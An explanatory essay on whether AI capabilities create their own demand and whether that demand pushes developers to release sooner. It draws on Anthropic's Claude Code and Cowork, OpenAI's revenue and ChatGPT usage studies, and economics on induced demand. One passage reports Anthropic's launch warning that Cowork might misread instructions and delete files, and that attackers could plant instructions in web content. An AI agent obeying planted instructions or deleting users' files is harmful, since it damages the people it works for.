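# Whether AI Capabilities Create Their Own Demand, and How That Demand Adds to the Pressure to Deploy

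## The claim and the steps it depends on

Economists have long argued over whether inventions meet existing wants or create new ones. For AI, the question matters to safety as well as commerce, because developers often learn what a system is good for only after the public has it. The claim examined here is that AI capability, meaning what a system can do when asked, creates its own demand, and that this demand then becomes a reason to release more AI and to release it sooner.

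Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool built on its model Claude, is about as clear a case as the industry offers of a capability creating its own demand. Boris Cherny, who joined Anthropic in September 2024, says in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that he made the first version in a couple of days to learn how the company's programming interface worked. Early on it could tell him what music he was playing, and when he posted this to his colleagues he got two reactions. Within weeks much of the company was using the tool every day, and according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it. Anthropic released it for programmers in 2025. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026)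 reports that people with no programming background then began using it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. In January 2026 Anthropic used the same technology in a simpler product for office work. According to the launch post, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the company did this because developers had used Claude Code for coding, as expected, and then for "almost everything else".

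By May, Claude Code had a sibling product, Claude Cowork, that people used mostly for work other than programming. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sampled 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations and found that business operations made up 33.4% and software development 8.7%. Some of that mix reflects the product's design, since Anthropic built Cowork for desk work and programmers still had Claude Code. The account of Claude Code's origin also needs qualifying, because Anthropic had already decided that any product it made should involve coding, though nobody there expected a bare text window. Cherny calls the situation he found a "product overhang", meaning that the model could already do the work but no product let it. The capability therefore came first, but few people could use it until somebody built a product for it.

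### Models, tokens and agents

A model is the trained program underneath such products, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turns input into output. Developers measure and sell its use in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word. According to *Building abundant intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, charged $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written for its model GPT‑5.6 Luna in July 2026, and ten times as much for the larger GPT‑5.6 Terra. Reading 500,000 tokens and writing 50,000 would have cost 16 cents on Luna and $1.60 on Terra.

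An agent is an AI system that works through many steps with little human input, using tools such as a web browser or a file system. A chatbot asked about expenses gives advice, while an agent such as Cowork makes the expense spreadsheet from a folder of screenshots. Every step uses tokens, so one request to an agent can use far more tokens than a chat reply.

Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given time, so which models count as frontier changes over time. When ChatGPT launched in 2022, the model behind it was at the frontier and could answer simple questions. Many developers keep the weights of their best models on computers they control. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

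Most consumers use a model through an app, either free or for a monthly fee. Software firms more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests, and pay by the token. The difference affects how new uses produce revenue. A subscriber who thinks of ten more things to ask costs more to serve but pays the same fee, at least until she upgrades, while an API customer pays for all ten. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, draws much the same distinction in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), though she adds that workplace subscriptions now include usage-based charges and that advertising helps support the free tier.

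Deployment means putting a system to real use, and it requires both release and adoption. Release is the developer's decision about whether to make a model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. Adoption is the decision of a person or organisation to use it. Anthropic released Cowork in stages, but the release dates don't show how many people adopted it. It became available to Max subscribers on 12 January 2026, to Pro subscribers on 16 January, to business plans on 23 January, and on Windows on 10 February.

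### Five steps and how each could fail

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. People who meet a new capability find uses for it that nobody had asked for.
2. Those uses become demand, in that people come back and pay with money or attention.
3. The demand presses on the people who decide on releases.
4. The pressure changes something that matters for safety: the timing of a release, the testing before it, who gets access, the safeguards, or the developer's readiness to withdraw the system.
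5. The revenue helps to build the next capability, and the sequence begins again.

Any of these steps could be false even if the others are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about one in three.

**New uses.** Surprising uses are easy to find in hindsight, so a fair test would record when the capability arrived, when anyone first asked for the use, and when people began it. The first step would fail if these records showed that people mostly used new systems for things they had already been requesting. OpenAI's experience suggests otherwise. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), the company writes that it was shocked by how quickly people adopted ChatGPT and by the creative uses they found. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology makes a broader version of the point: AI companions surprised most observers,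 while the election manipulation that many had forecast did not materialise. Neither source shows that every advance brings new uses, and a quarter without new uses after an upgrade would not show that no advance does. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) models a worker who divides limited time between doing a task and supervising a tool that does it. In that model, a small improvement can change use a great deal if the tool was already close to being worth the supervision, and otherwise change nothing. A test should therefore look for new uses among tasks that the previous system did almost well enough.

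**Demand.** Many capabilities go unused. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that among active, paying users of ChatGPT's enterprise version, 19% had never tried its data analysis and 14% had never used its reasoning mode. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effects on labour, lists cost, data, complementary investment, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance as the factors that come between ability and use. If people tried a capability's new uses once and dropped them, or left it unused at a price they could easily afford, the second step would fail for that capability.

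In theory, greater capability can even reduce deployment. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm weighing an AI system's usefulness against the cyber risk it brings. If the firm's governance is weak, the best level of deployment first falls and then rises as capability increases. The firm's value in the model is half the square of that deployment level, so it falls when deployment falls, and a firm offered a frontier system may sensibly keep its old one. The model covers a single firm with no competitors. A firm that feared losing business to a faster-moving rival might adopt the new system anyway. The second step would then hold, but competition would be part of the cause.

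Deployment pressure is what a decision-maker expects to lose by releasing a product later, more narrowly, with stricter safeguards, or not at all. Customers' requests for a product add to this pressure, and so does demand that the developer only expects. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing in anticipation of growth, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that its customers can leave at any time. A company in that position needs people to want its next product, whether or not anyone has asked for it.

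The third step would fail if customer demand had no effect on release dates, which instead depended on something else, such as a rival's launch or the end of a training run. It would also be doubtful if developers often held back products with long waiting lists and seemed to lose nothing by it. Developers' own explanations are weak evidence, because a company loses nothing by telling the public that its customers wanted more. For example, Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) relays Anthropic's account that users who used Claude Code for nontechnical tasks pushed the company to build Cowork, which may well be true.

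**Effects on safety.** This step is the hardest to establish, as can be seen with Cowork, which Cherny's team built in about a week and a half. At launch, Anthropic warned that Claude might misread an instruction and delete files, and that attackers could plant instructions in material Claude found on the internet. It also described agent safety as still under development across the industry. Nolan reports that the company added protection against deletion after a user accidentally removed files, so at least one safeguard came after the release. But Anthropic also ran Cowork inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the computer, and opened it to a limited group first. It said it released Cowork early to learn what people would use it for. We can't attribute the late safeguard to demand without knowing what Anthropic would have done if nobody had been waiting for the product.

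Comparing products could give better evidence of whether demand affects safety. If systems in high demand receive the same tests and safeguards as systems in low demand, and if developers withdraw popular systems as readily as obscure ones, then demand may shift a lot of money without affecting safety.

**The next capability.** By Williams's figures, Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Sales on that scale could pay for a lot of research, but the fifth step holds only if they finance work that would not otherwise have happened and that work produces capability. The chain would stop at the fourth step if investors would have paid for the same models without any customers, or if the extra spending bought little improvement.

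### A weak reading and a strong one

On the weak reading, capability uncovers demand, and demand is one of several reasons to deploy. This reading requires the first four steps to hold often enough to matter, but it doesn't require the fifth. If it claimed only that some demand follows some capability, which happens in every industry, no evidence could count against it. The weak reading is therefore useful only if demand changes decisions that rivalry, financing or governments would not have changed.

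The strong reading is that each advance attracts its own customers, whose money pays for the next advance, with no outside push needed. OpenAI comes close to saying this about its own business. Friar describes a flywheel in which computing power yields better models, better models increase adoption, and revenue from adoption buys more computing power. "The cycle compounds," she writes. Her figures are as follows.

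| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Annualised revenue (billions of dollars) | 2 | 6 | more than 20 |

That is roughly $10 billion for each gigawatt in all three years. Such a steady ratio is consistent with a company that sells nearly all the computing power it can get, which is how Friar interprets it; she believes more capacity would have brought in customers faster. The ratio is decent evidence that computing power leads to revenue, but much weaker evidence that revenue leads to new computing power, because others were also paying for it. Six months later, OpenAI named private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as supports for its growth. The loop may continue without investors, but three years of figures from one company cannot settle whether it would. The dispute is over the loop gain, which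 is how much further capability one unit of added capability produces through demand and revenue. If the gain is one or more, the loop sustains itself.

Evidence against the strong reading does not refute the weak one. The two also call for different remedies. If demand is one pressure among several, a developer can do a good deal to manage it at release, through staged access or a firm testing period. If the loop sustains itself, delaying a release slows one cycle, and anyone who wants to slow the whole loop would have to act on the investment behind it.

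### Restraint before a sale and after it

The order in which capability and demand arise matters because it changes the consequences of holding a model back. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw a week before launch can wait without interrupting any customer's business. After launch, responding to the same flaw is much more expensive. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond when a released model turns out to be dangerous, describes the consequences. Restricting the model may break tools that other firms have built on it, including some that users depend on for mental health or computer security. Customers may be due refunds. Service contracts may promise minimum uptime or a fix within a set period, and the paper recommends exceptions for extreme cases so that these clauses do not push a developer into putting a dangerous model back online. It also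 recommends that developers estimate the likely costs before they deploy, so that their later decisions about a dangerous model do not depend on money.

The size of the difference depends on where the demand came from. A delay before release does people little harm that they would notice if they come to want the product only after encountering it. But if they wanted it all along and could not have it, the delay harms them from the start, even though none of them has a contract for the product.

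The period when a developer can easily shelve a capability can end before launch. Much of Anthropic was using Claude Code daily while it was still an internal prototype, so the company's own engineers would already have resisted a decision to shelve it. Computing contracts signed years ahead can also make a model harder to shelve, even before it exists. And when a rival already sells something comparable, the public has already encountered the capability, whether or not the developer releases its own version.

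With open-weight models, the developer has little chance to hold back after release. It can publish a warning or a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

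## Latent, created and induced demand

Latent demand is a want that people had before the product existed but could not satisfy at a price they could afford. Created demand is a want that people form only after encountering the product. Induced demand is the extra use that follows when supply grows or when using the product takes less money, time or trouble.

Latent and created demand differ in whether a person's willingness to pay has changed. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $30 for a Spanish version of her lease, but a translator charges $200, so she goes without. When a program can do the job for a few cents, she uses it. Her demand was latent, because she would have paid the $30 all along. Now suppose a friend sends her an AI-made cartoon about her own dog. The day before, she would have paid nothing for such a thing, but now she would pay $5 a month, so this demand is created. In economic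 terms, she moves along an existing demand curve when she gets the lease translated, whereas seeing the cartoon shifts her demand curve.

Induced demand is a quantity, and we can't tell from the quantity alone where the wants came from. Once translation costs a few cents, the tenant may also use the program to translate the school newsletter and the boiler manual. All of this extra demand is induced, and most of it is also latent, since she would have liked to read the newsletter before but not enough to pay $200.

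Marketing scholars distinguish between needs, wants and demands. *Adapting Market Research to The Rapid Evolution of Needs for New Products* (von Hippel, 1992) includes Philip Kotler's version of the distinction. A need is a felt lack of something basic, such as food. A want is a desire for a particular thing that would meet the need, and a demand is a want backed by the willingness and ability to buy. A hungry person may want both soup and caviar but have a demand only for the soup.

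Say's law concerns demand across a whole economy, not demand for a single product, although its slogan, "supply creates its own demand", sounds like the claim about AI. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued in the early nineteenth century that producing one thing gives people the means to buy other things. A baker who sells bread can pay a shoemaker, so the bread creates demand for shoes. Say's followers concluded that an economy as a whole could not produce too much of everything. John Maynard Keynes attacked that conclusion in 1936, and most economists since have accepted that total spending can fall short of what an economy is able to produce. If a developer spent a billion dollars on a model that nobody wanted, its engineers and chip suppliers would spend the billion on other things, which is consistent with Say's law.

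### Wants that come from production

The best-known argument about created demand is from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Galbraith (1958), in *The Affluent Society*, gave it a chapter of its own and called it the dependence effect. Laid out in steps, the argument in *The Dependence Effect* is this:

1. The case for producing more rests on the urgency of the wants that the goods will satisfy.
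2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it. It can't be urgent if somebody had to contrive it for him, least of all the producer of the goods.
3. As a society grows richer, the process of satisfying wants creates more and more of them. This happens passively, when one household's purchase becomes the neighbour's wish, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship.
4. So the urgency of wants can no longer justify the production, and we can no longer assume that people are better off at a higher level of output than at a lower one.

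Galbraith did not object to frivolous wants. He wrote that if demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts or orange squash every morning, there would be every reason to find him some. But he thought the case for doing so was doubtful if the man had cultivated the demons himself.

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith, accepting most of the third step but rejecting the second. He argued that our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. Nobody would want literature if nobody had written any. By Galbraith's reasoning, Jane Austen's novels would therefore have little value, and neither would schools' efforts to give children a taste for them. Hayek also thought Galbraith's wording blurred the claim that producers together shape the surroundings in which people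 learn what they like with the claim that a single producer can determine what a particular customer will want. He accepted only the first claim, because rival producers also try to influence that customer and she sees what her neighbours do.

Hayek is right that we cannot tell how much a want matters from the fact that it is learned. But his examples show only that a learned want can be important. Galbraith can still make the more modest point that when people did not miss a thing before it arrived, their eagerness for it afterwards is poor evidence that they are better off. Hayek also conceded that if a producer really could determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". In 1961 the producer's tools were catalogues and advertisements. A chatbot that talks to the same person every evening, remembers what she told it and adjusts to her is a stronger tool.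 Hayek's argument that producers cannot determine wants therefore needs fresh evidence in the case of AI companions, though his argument about learned wants does not.

Both men treated wants as arriving complete, whether from a neighbour or an advertiser. People also work out what they want by trying things, and this may be the most common way for demand to form around new software. Von Hippel describes a study by Jürgen Hauschildt of 308 firms deciding whether to buy or lease a computer. In the textbooks of the time, a firm settled its goal and then looked for a machine. Hauschildt found that firms were still setting and changing their goals well into the search, as they learned what the machines could do. Software developers had similar trouble with customers, who would agree a specification and then, when the program was built, say that it met the specification but was not what they needed.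 The developers turned to rough prototypes, made in a day or a few days, so that customers could find out what they needed by using them.

Steve Jobs told Business Week in 1998 that people often don't know what they want until someone shows it to them. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* treats the remark as an example of the process that Galbraith criticised. The remark could equally describe latent demand that customers couldn't put into words. Teubal and Twiss (1979), in *On User Needs and Need Determination*, take a position in between. They argue that a new product comes before its market and its demand curve, but meets a more general need that people already had. On that view, most new products involve both a latent need and a created want for a particular way of meeting it.

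### Doctors and roads

In medicine, the seller often decides how much the customer buys. A doctor who recommends an operation may also earn the fee for it, and few patients can judge the advice. Economists call the result supplier-induced demand. *Competition and physician-induced demand in a healthcare market with regulated price*, a study of Ghana, follows Thomas McGuire in defining it as care beyond what doctors believe is necessary, which they recommend to raise their income. According to Roemer's law, a related rule of thumb in health planning, hospital beds built for an insured population will be filled.

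The easiest test for induced demand, comparing the number of surgeons with the number of operations, is a poor one. Victor Fuchs found that 10% more surgeons per head went with 3% more surgery per head, but surgeons may well settle where people want operations. Gruber and Owings (1994), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, instead looked for something that cut doctors' incomes without changing what their patients needed. They used the 13.5% fall in American fertility between 1970 and 1982, which left obstetricians with fewer births to attend. Caesareans, which paid better than normal births, rose more in states where fertility fell further. The effect was modest, with a 10% fall in fertility raising the chance of a caesarean by about 0.6 percentage points. When fertility fell another 10% between 1989 and 1996, caesarean rates fell too, possibly because the spread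 of managed care had removed much of the financial reason to prefer the operation.

If inducement depends on the patient's ignorance, it should fail with patients who are doctors. Johnson and Rehavi (2015), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, found that mothers who were physicians were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean than similar mothers who were not. Differences in the doctors and hospitals they used explained only a quarter of that gap. Austin Frakt notes in *Physician-mothers have lower C-section rates* that physicians also had the same rate of caesareans whether or not an HMO, an insurer that provides care itself, owned the hospital. He takes this to mean that information protects patients from their doctors' incentives. *Studying supplier-induced demand in healthcare* calls the wider evidence for inducement strong, while the Ghana study calls it mixed. I think the evidence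 on caesareans in the United States is hard to explain without inducement.

A firm that pays for an AI agent by the token is in a similar position to the patient, because the agent determines how many steps to take and the developer charges for each. Unlike a woman in labour, though, the firm can protect itself by running the same job on a rival's agent and comparing the bills.

On roads, nobody has to persuade the driver. Drivers pay for a trip mostly in time, and a new lane makes every trip a little quicker, so people make trips that were not worth the time before. Traffic builds until the delays put people off again. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured how far this goes in 228 American metropolitan areas, with data from 1983, 1993 and 2003. They estimated an equation of the form

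ln(traffic) = constant + ρ × ln(lane kilometres) + other features of the city,

in which ρ is the percentage by which traffic rises when the length of highway lanes rises by 1%. If ρ is zero, new lanes only thin out the existing traffic. If it is one, traffic grows in step with the lanes and congestion stays as it was.

A simple comparison of cities can mislead, because planners may build roads where traffic is already growing, or to prop up a city in decline. Duranton and Turner therefore needed something that had affected how many highways a city got but had no other connection with how much its people drive today. They used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, the railway lines of 1898, and the routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Old tracks and trails often became roads, and explorers in the 1840s could hardly have anticipated commuting in 2003. The method depends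 on adequate controls for population and geography, since explorers and railway companies also headed for attractive places. It gave a ρ of 1.03, compared with 0.86 from a plain comparison of cities and 1.00 from a comparison of changes over time, so the result hardly depends on using the historical plan and routes.

They then asked where the new traffic came from, and could only give ranges.

| Source of the extra interstate traffic | Share of the increase |
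|---|---|
| Households driving more | 9–39% |
| Trucks and other commercial driving | 19–29% |
| People moving to the city | 5–21% |
| Traffic diverted from other roads | 0–10% |

The estimated shares of the four sources add up to between 33% and 99%, so together they may explain only a third of the increase or nearly all of it. Diversion is small even at its upper end, so new lanes mostly bring new driving. The commercial counterpart of diversion is business stealing, in which a product wins sales from its rivals without adding to the total market. A boom in the use of one AI model could consist largely of business stealing.

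Even with an elasticity of one, new roads may explain only a small part of the growth in traffic. Over the twenty years, interstate traffic in the average metropolitan area rose by 105%, while lane kilometres rose by 12%. By Duranton and Turner's estimate, the new lanes would account for about 13 of the 105 percentage points. Similarly, AI use can respond strongly to supply, or to efficiency, as William Stanley Jevons argued for coal, and still grow mostly for other reasons.

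### Whether wants call forth inventions

If existing wants determine what people invent, then demand comes before capability, and the claim that AI capabilities create their own demand gets the order backwards. Economists have debated this for decades as demand pull versus technology push.

Jacob Schmookler made the case for demand pull in the 1950s and 1960s. According to *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982), he reasoned that the ability to invent is widespread and is used where it is profitable, and that a larger market offers more profit and makes inventors more likely to come across a problem to solve. Schmookler counted patents on capital goods, such as machinery, by the industry that would use them, and compared the counts with each industry's investment. In samples of up to 23 industries, investment statistically accounted for 85 to 92% of the variation in patents,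 and an industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many patents on goods for its use.

Scherer repeated the test on a much broader sample, the 15,112 patents that 443 large companies received between June 1976 and March 1977, of which 8,875 had identifiable industries of use. He found a weaker link between demand and patents. Investment accounted for about 54% of the variation in capital-goods patents across 245 industries, while comparable measures of demand accounted for less than 20% of the variation in patents on industrial materials. In the version of the analysis closest to Schmookler's, doubling an industry's investment was associated with about 60% more patents. Scherer had also expected patents to lag behind demand, but he found no lag. He suggested that inventors might anticipate demand. Another possibility is that promising inventions encourage industries to invest,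 in which case some of the causation runs from invention to investment.

Other researchers asked companies where their successful innovations had come from and concluded that market demand had prompted most of them. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the most quoted of these studies and judged many of the findings invalid. They argued that the studies defined demand so broadly that it included almost any influence on a project. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, similarly argued that because human wants are limitless, some want lies behind every invention that sells. To show that demand drove an innovation, researchers would have to show that the demand curve facing the firm had shifted.

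In one of the surveys Chidamber and Kon review, Myers and Marquis reported in 1969 that market factors were the main stimulus for 45% of innovations, manufacturing factors for 30% and technical opportunity for 21%. They then added the manufacturing cases to the market ones and described three-quarters of innovations as responses to demand. But a factory's need to waste less steel is not a request from a customer. Chidamber and Kon also note that surveys of successful products leave out those that a company dropped before their market had time to develop, and that companies in difficulty tend to drop the more novel projects first. High-fructose corn syrup, a great commercial success, might never have appeared in a survey of customers' requests, because it grew out of medical research on cell metabolism.

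Demand still matters, and Mowery and Rosenberg held that both demand and supply are crucial. Demand may encourage refinements more than breakthroughs. Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, found that filings of the most highly cited wind power patents fell steeply just as government policy was creating a multibillion-dollar market.

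In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described how push and pull reinforce each other in general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Many industries use these technologies, which keep improving and make it worthwhile for those industries to invent things of their own. A better chip raises the return on designing a better computer or hearing aid, and more computers and hearing aids raise the return on improving the chip, so it is of little use to ask which came first. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, however, both sides invest too little and too late, because the chipmaker ignores part of the benefit that a better chip brings to computer makers, and computer makers ignore part of the benefit that their inventions bring to the chipmaker.

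AI models fit the description well. Claude Code made an existing model more valuable to programmers, and their use of it gave Anthropic more reason to improve the model's coding. But we can't tell from the theory whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

It does matter who finds the applications, and small samples from two companies suggest that suppliers miss some important ones. Von Hippel reports whether the idea for each of 20 telephone services and 18 improvements to a line of glass polarisers came from the manufacturer or from a customer. Fourteen of the 38 innovations required customers to change their own systems, and all fourteen began with a customer's request. The manufacturers' own ideas worked with what customers already had. If AI is similar, developers can foresee the uses that fit into existing work, and will learn from customers about the uses that require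 people to reorganise it.

### A test for latent demand

People's accounts of what they always wanted are unreliable once they have the product, so the useful evidence of latent demand dates from before they had it. The better sign is that they paid for costly substitutes. Unsuccessful searches, waiting lists and home-made versions also count, and they matter most among people who could not have afforded the substitutes.

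Translation is a clear case of latent demand. Governments, publishers and courts have paid translators for centuries, and immigrants have long relied on their bilingual children, which is free but often embarrassing. At ten cents a word, a 100,000-word book costs $10,000 to translate. At July 2026 prices, OpenAI's small model Luna could read that many words and write as many again for about 19 cents. Since people were already paying $10,000, demand must be much larger at 19 cents, even if the cheaper translation needs an editor. The search engine AltaVista had already put a free translator on the web in 1997, so the demand left for recent language models to meet was for translations better than the free ones.

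Private tutoring passes the test too, and here the substitute is the service that the software imitates. Families in many countries spend heavily on it. When China banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects in 2021, some of the trade went underground, which is a strong sign of demand. It is less clear what the families were buying. A tutor explains fractions, but she also comes at a regular time and notices whether the homework is done. A program that only explains fractions may meet less of the demand than the spending on tutors suggests.

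Whether demand for AI companions was latent or created depends on how one describes the product. People have always sought company, and lonely people have paid for telephone chat lines and, in Japan, for rented friends, but hardly anyone was looking for an attachment to a piece of software. Yet that want could form quickly. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned people's statements back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, began a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room. She can't have been longing for such a program beforehand. It seems fair to say that the need for company was latent and the want for this form of it is largely created, which is why companions surprised many forecasters who knew that people were lonely.

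AI-made video feeds come closest to pure created demand. Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of generated clips in September 2025, and it would be hard to find anyone who had been paying for a worse version or complaining that there was none. People already spent hours watching free short videos made by other people, so when a viewer moves from one feed to the other, only the extra time she spends is new demand. The feeds also meet some latent demand, since people had used face-swapping apps to put themselves and their friends into scenes, but a person can want a joke to send to a friend without wanting an endless feed.

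As these cases show, the test can go wrong because of how one describes the need. Almost any product passes if the description is broad enough, which is the mistake Mowery and Rosenberg found in the innovation surveys. It helps to ask the narrower question of whether the people who bought the substitute would have accepted this product instead. The test also misses wants that nobody expressed because nobody thought they could be met. It sorts customers more reliably than products, since the same chatbot can be a cheap translator to one person and a new companion to another.

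Passing the test does not guarantee a large market. Travellers had always paid more to arrive sooner, and in the 1960s airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes, Anglo-French airliners that crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. The aircraft worked, but it was noisy and burned a lot of fuel, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Too few travellers wanted speed enough to pay the price of a Concorde ticket, and only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. The last retired in 2003.

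AT&T's Picturephone, a video telephone that the company offered in Pittsburgh from 1970 for $160 a month, did worse. It never had more than about 500 subscribers, partly because they could call only each other. Those sales were a poor guide to whether people wanted video calls, which became popular decades later, when phones came with cameras and calls cost almost nothing. If a capability finds no customers in its first year, people may not want it, or it may still cost too much and have too few other users.

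### What a delay costs

When a product that would meet latent demand is delayed, people lose the value they would have got from it, minus whatever they get from the best substitute in the meantime. The tenant with the English lease loses nearly $30 of value if no cheap translator exists. If a free one already does a passable job, she loses only the difference in quality. Strong latent demand for translation is therefore a good argument against delaying the first decent translator, but a weak argument against delaying another once several exist. Developers that cite the public's needs to justify releasing a model would have to show what it does for people that the previous one could not.

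Hayek's point about literature applies even to created demand, where nobody notices the delay. A person who has never read Austen has lost something even though she doesn't feel it, and people who have to wait for a product they would come to value greatly may also lose something real. But nobody can measure that loss in advance by asking them. Future users also can't press for the release of a product they don't yet want, so any pressure at that stage has to come from the developer's own forecasts, its investors or its rivals.

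This changes after release. A man might have no thought of an AI companion in March and be talking to one every night by June. If the developer withdraws it in July, he loses something he values, and it makes no difference to him how recently he came to want it.

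## New uses that appear after a capability arrives

The history of Claude Code shows that people sometimes find uses nobody had asked for, but it doesn't show what share of AI use is of this kind. Companies that supply AI log every request, and several have published summaries showing that total use has grown greatly. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the company, which passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models through a single API, handled 25 times as many tokens in the year to November 2026 as in the year before. But total use can grow a lot without anyone finding a new use.

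### Four ways for use to grow

A supplier's total can rise for four reasons:

1. People who had never used AI start using it.
2. Existing users bring it more jobs.
3. Customers move jobs they already gave to a rival's AI, which is business stealing.
4. The same job takes more tokens.

For a single supplier,

total tokens = users × jobs per user × tokens per job.

Suppose that over a year a supplier's number of users doubles, each user submits 50% more jobs, and each job takes four times as many tokens. Total tokens rise twelvefold, but the number of jobs only triples. If all the new users came from a rival, where they had each submitted as many jobs as other users, the two suppliers together are doing only 50% more jobs than before.

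Any new uses will be among the extra tasks people give an AI after a capability arrives, but many of those tasks are familiar. For example, a student who asks for help with two essays a week instead of one has not found a new use.

### ChatGPT's sign-up cohorts

The best public evidence on the first two sources of growth comes from OpenAI's records. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted every message on ChatGPT's consumer plans from its launch in November 2022, excluding business and school plans. They also sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted these messages by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so the researchers never read them.

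Users sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many. To separate the effect of new users from that of heavier use, the researchers grouped people by the quarter in which they signed up and divided each group's daily messages by its number of active members that week. People who signed up earlier sent more messages throughout. Use per person was flat through most of 2024, then rose in every group at once. Even the earliest users, whose total had slipped during 2023, were sending more messages than ever by mid-2025.

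In a study of ChatGPT use, people who joined in early 2023 and people who joined in early 2024 increased their use at the same time. If the increase had come from practice, the earlier group would have increased its use about a year sooner. Researchers can't fully separate the effects of time since sign-up, the current date, and the kind of people who signed up at a given time, because the date is the sign-up date plus the time since then. A steady trend in one can look like trends in the others, but an abrupt change is easier to interpret. David Deming, a co-author, reads this one as a time effect, meaning that the product had improved for everyone. The paper names two causes, better models and users "slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities".

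The second cause is close to the claim that capability creates demand. It does not fit the timing if each person makes the discoveries alone, but it fits better if people copy one another. When somebody posts a way to plan a holiday with ChatGPT, old and new users can learn it in the same week. Other changes also reached everyone at about the same time. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in late 2024 and opened it to free users over the following months, and Apple connected ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024. These changes made the product more useful or easier to reach without making the underlying model more capable.

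Frontier models probably explain little of the rise in use. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, only about 5% of users had paid subscriptions in April 2025, and most of the rest were using weaker free models. OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1 to subscribers in December 2024. A capability may take many months to reach ordinary users after it is announced, which makes it hard to date the "arrival" that new uses are supposed to follow.

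The average could also rise if light users left, since the calculation counts only people active that week. But they would have had to leave every cohort at the same time, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The rise did not continue smoothly. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, a news article on the study, notes that people who had joined by March 2025 sent messages at a flat rate for three months from June, and so attributes that summer's growth entirely to newer users. School holidays may be part of the reason, since about a tenth of all messages ask for tutoring or teaching, and people under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that visits to ChatGPT's website were roughly flat from September 2025, while visits to Google's Gemini grew from a smaller base. Some ChatGPT users may have switched to Gemini,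 and others may have moved from the website to the app, where Epoch AI found much heavier use.

### What the extra messages were for

Chatterji and colleagues published each topic's share of messages. They found that total messages rose slightly more than fivefold between July 2024 and July 2025, so combining the shares with a fivefold rise gives a rough idea of how much each topic grew.

| Topic | Share, July 2024 | Share, July 2025 | Approximate growth in messages |
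|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 3 times |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 5 times |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | 9 times |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | 2 times |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% | 18 times |

Technical help's share fell by more than half, although its volume roughly doubled. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to coding agents and the API, which their records do not cover. Information seeking grew quickly, but the researchers call it a very close substitute for web search, so much of its growth probably came from people who would otherwise have used a search engine.

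Image generation is better evidence that a new capability brings new use. The share of ChatGPT use involving images spiked in April 2025, within weeks of OpenAI releasing a much better image generator, then fell but stayed above its old level. This fits the prediction that an improvement changes use most where the previous tool was almost good enough, since ChatGPT could already make pictures, though less well. But some of these people had switched from other image generators they were paying for, such as Midjourney, so their use was not new.

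The records are worse for identifying entirely new uses. The researchers fixed the classifier's 24 categories in advance, so any new use went under an old heading or "other". If a woman photographs her broken boiler and asks which part to order, the message might count as image analysis or how-to advice. Neither label shows that she would previously have called a plumber or gone without hot water.

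### Customers who stay

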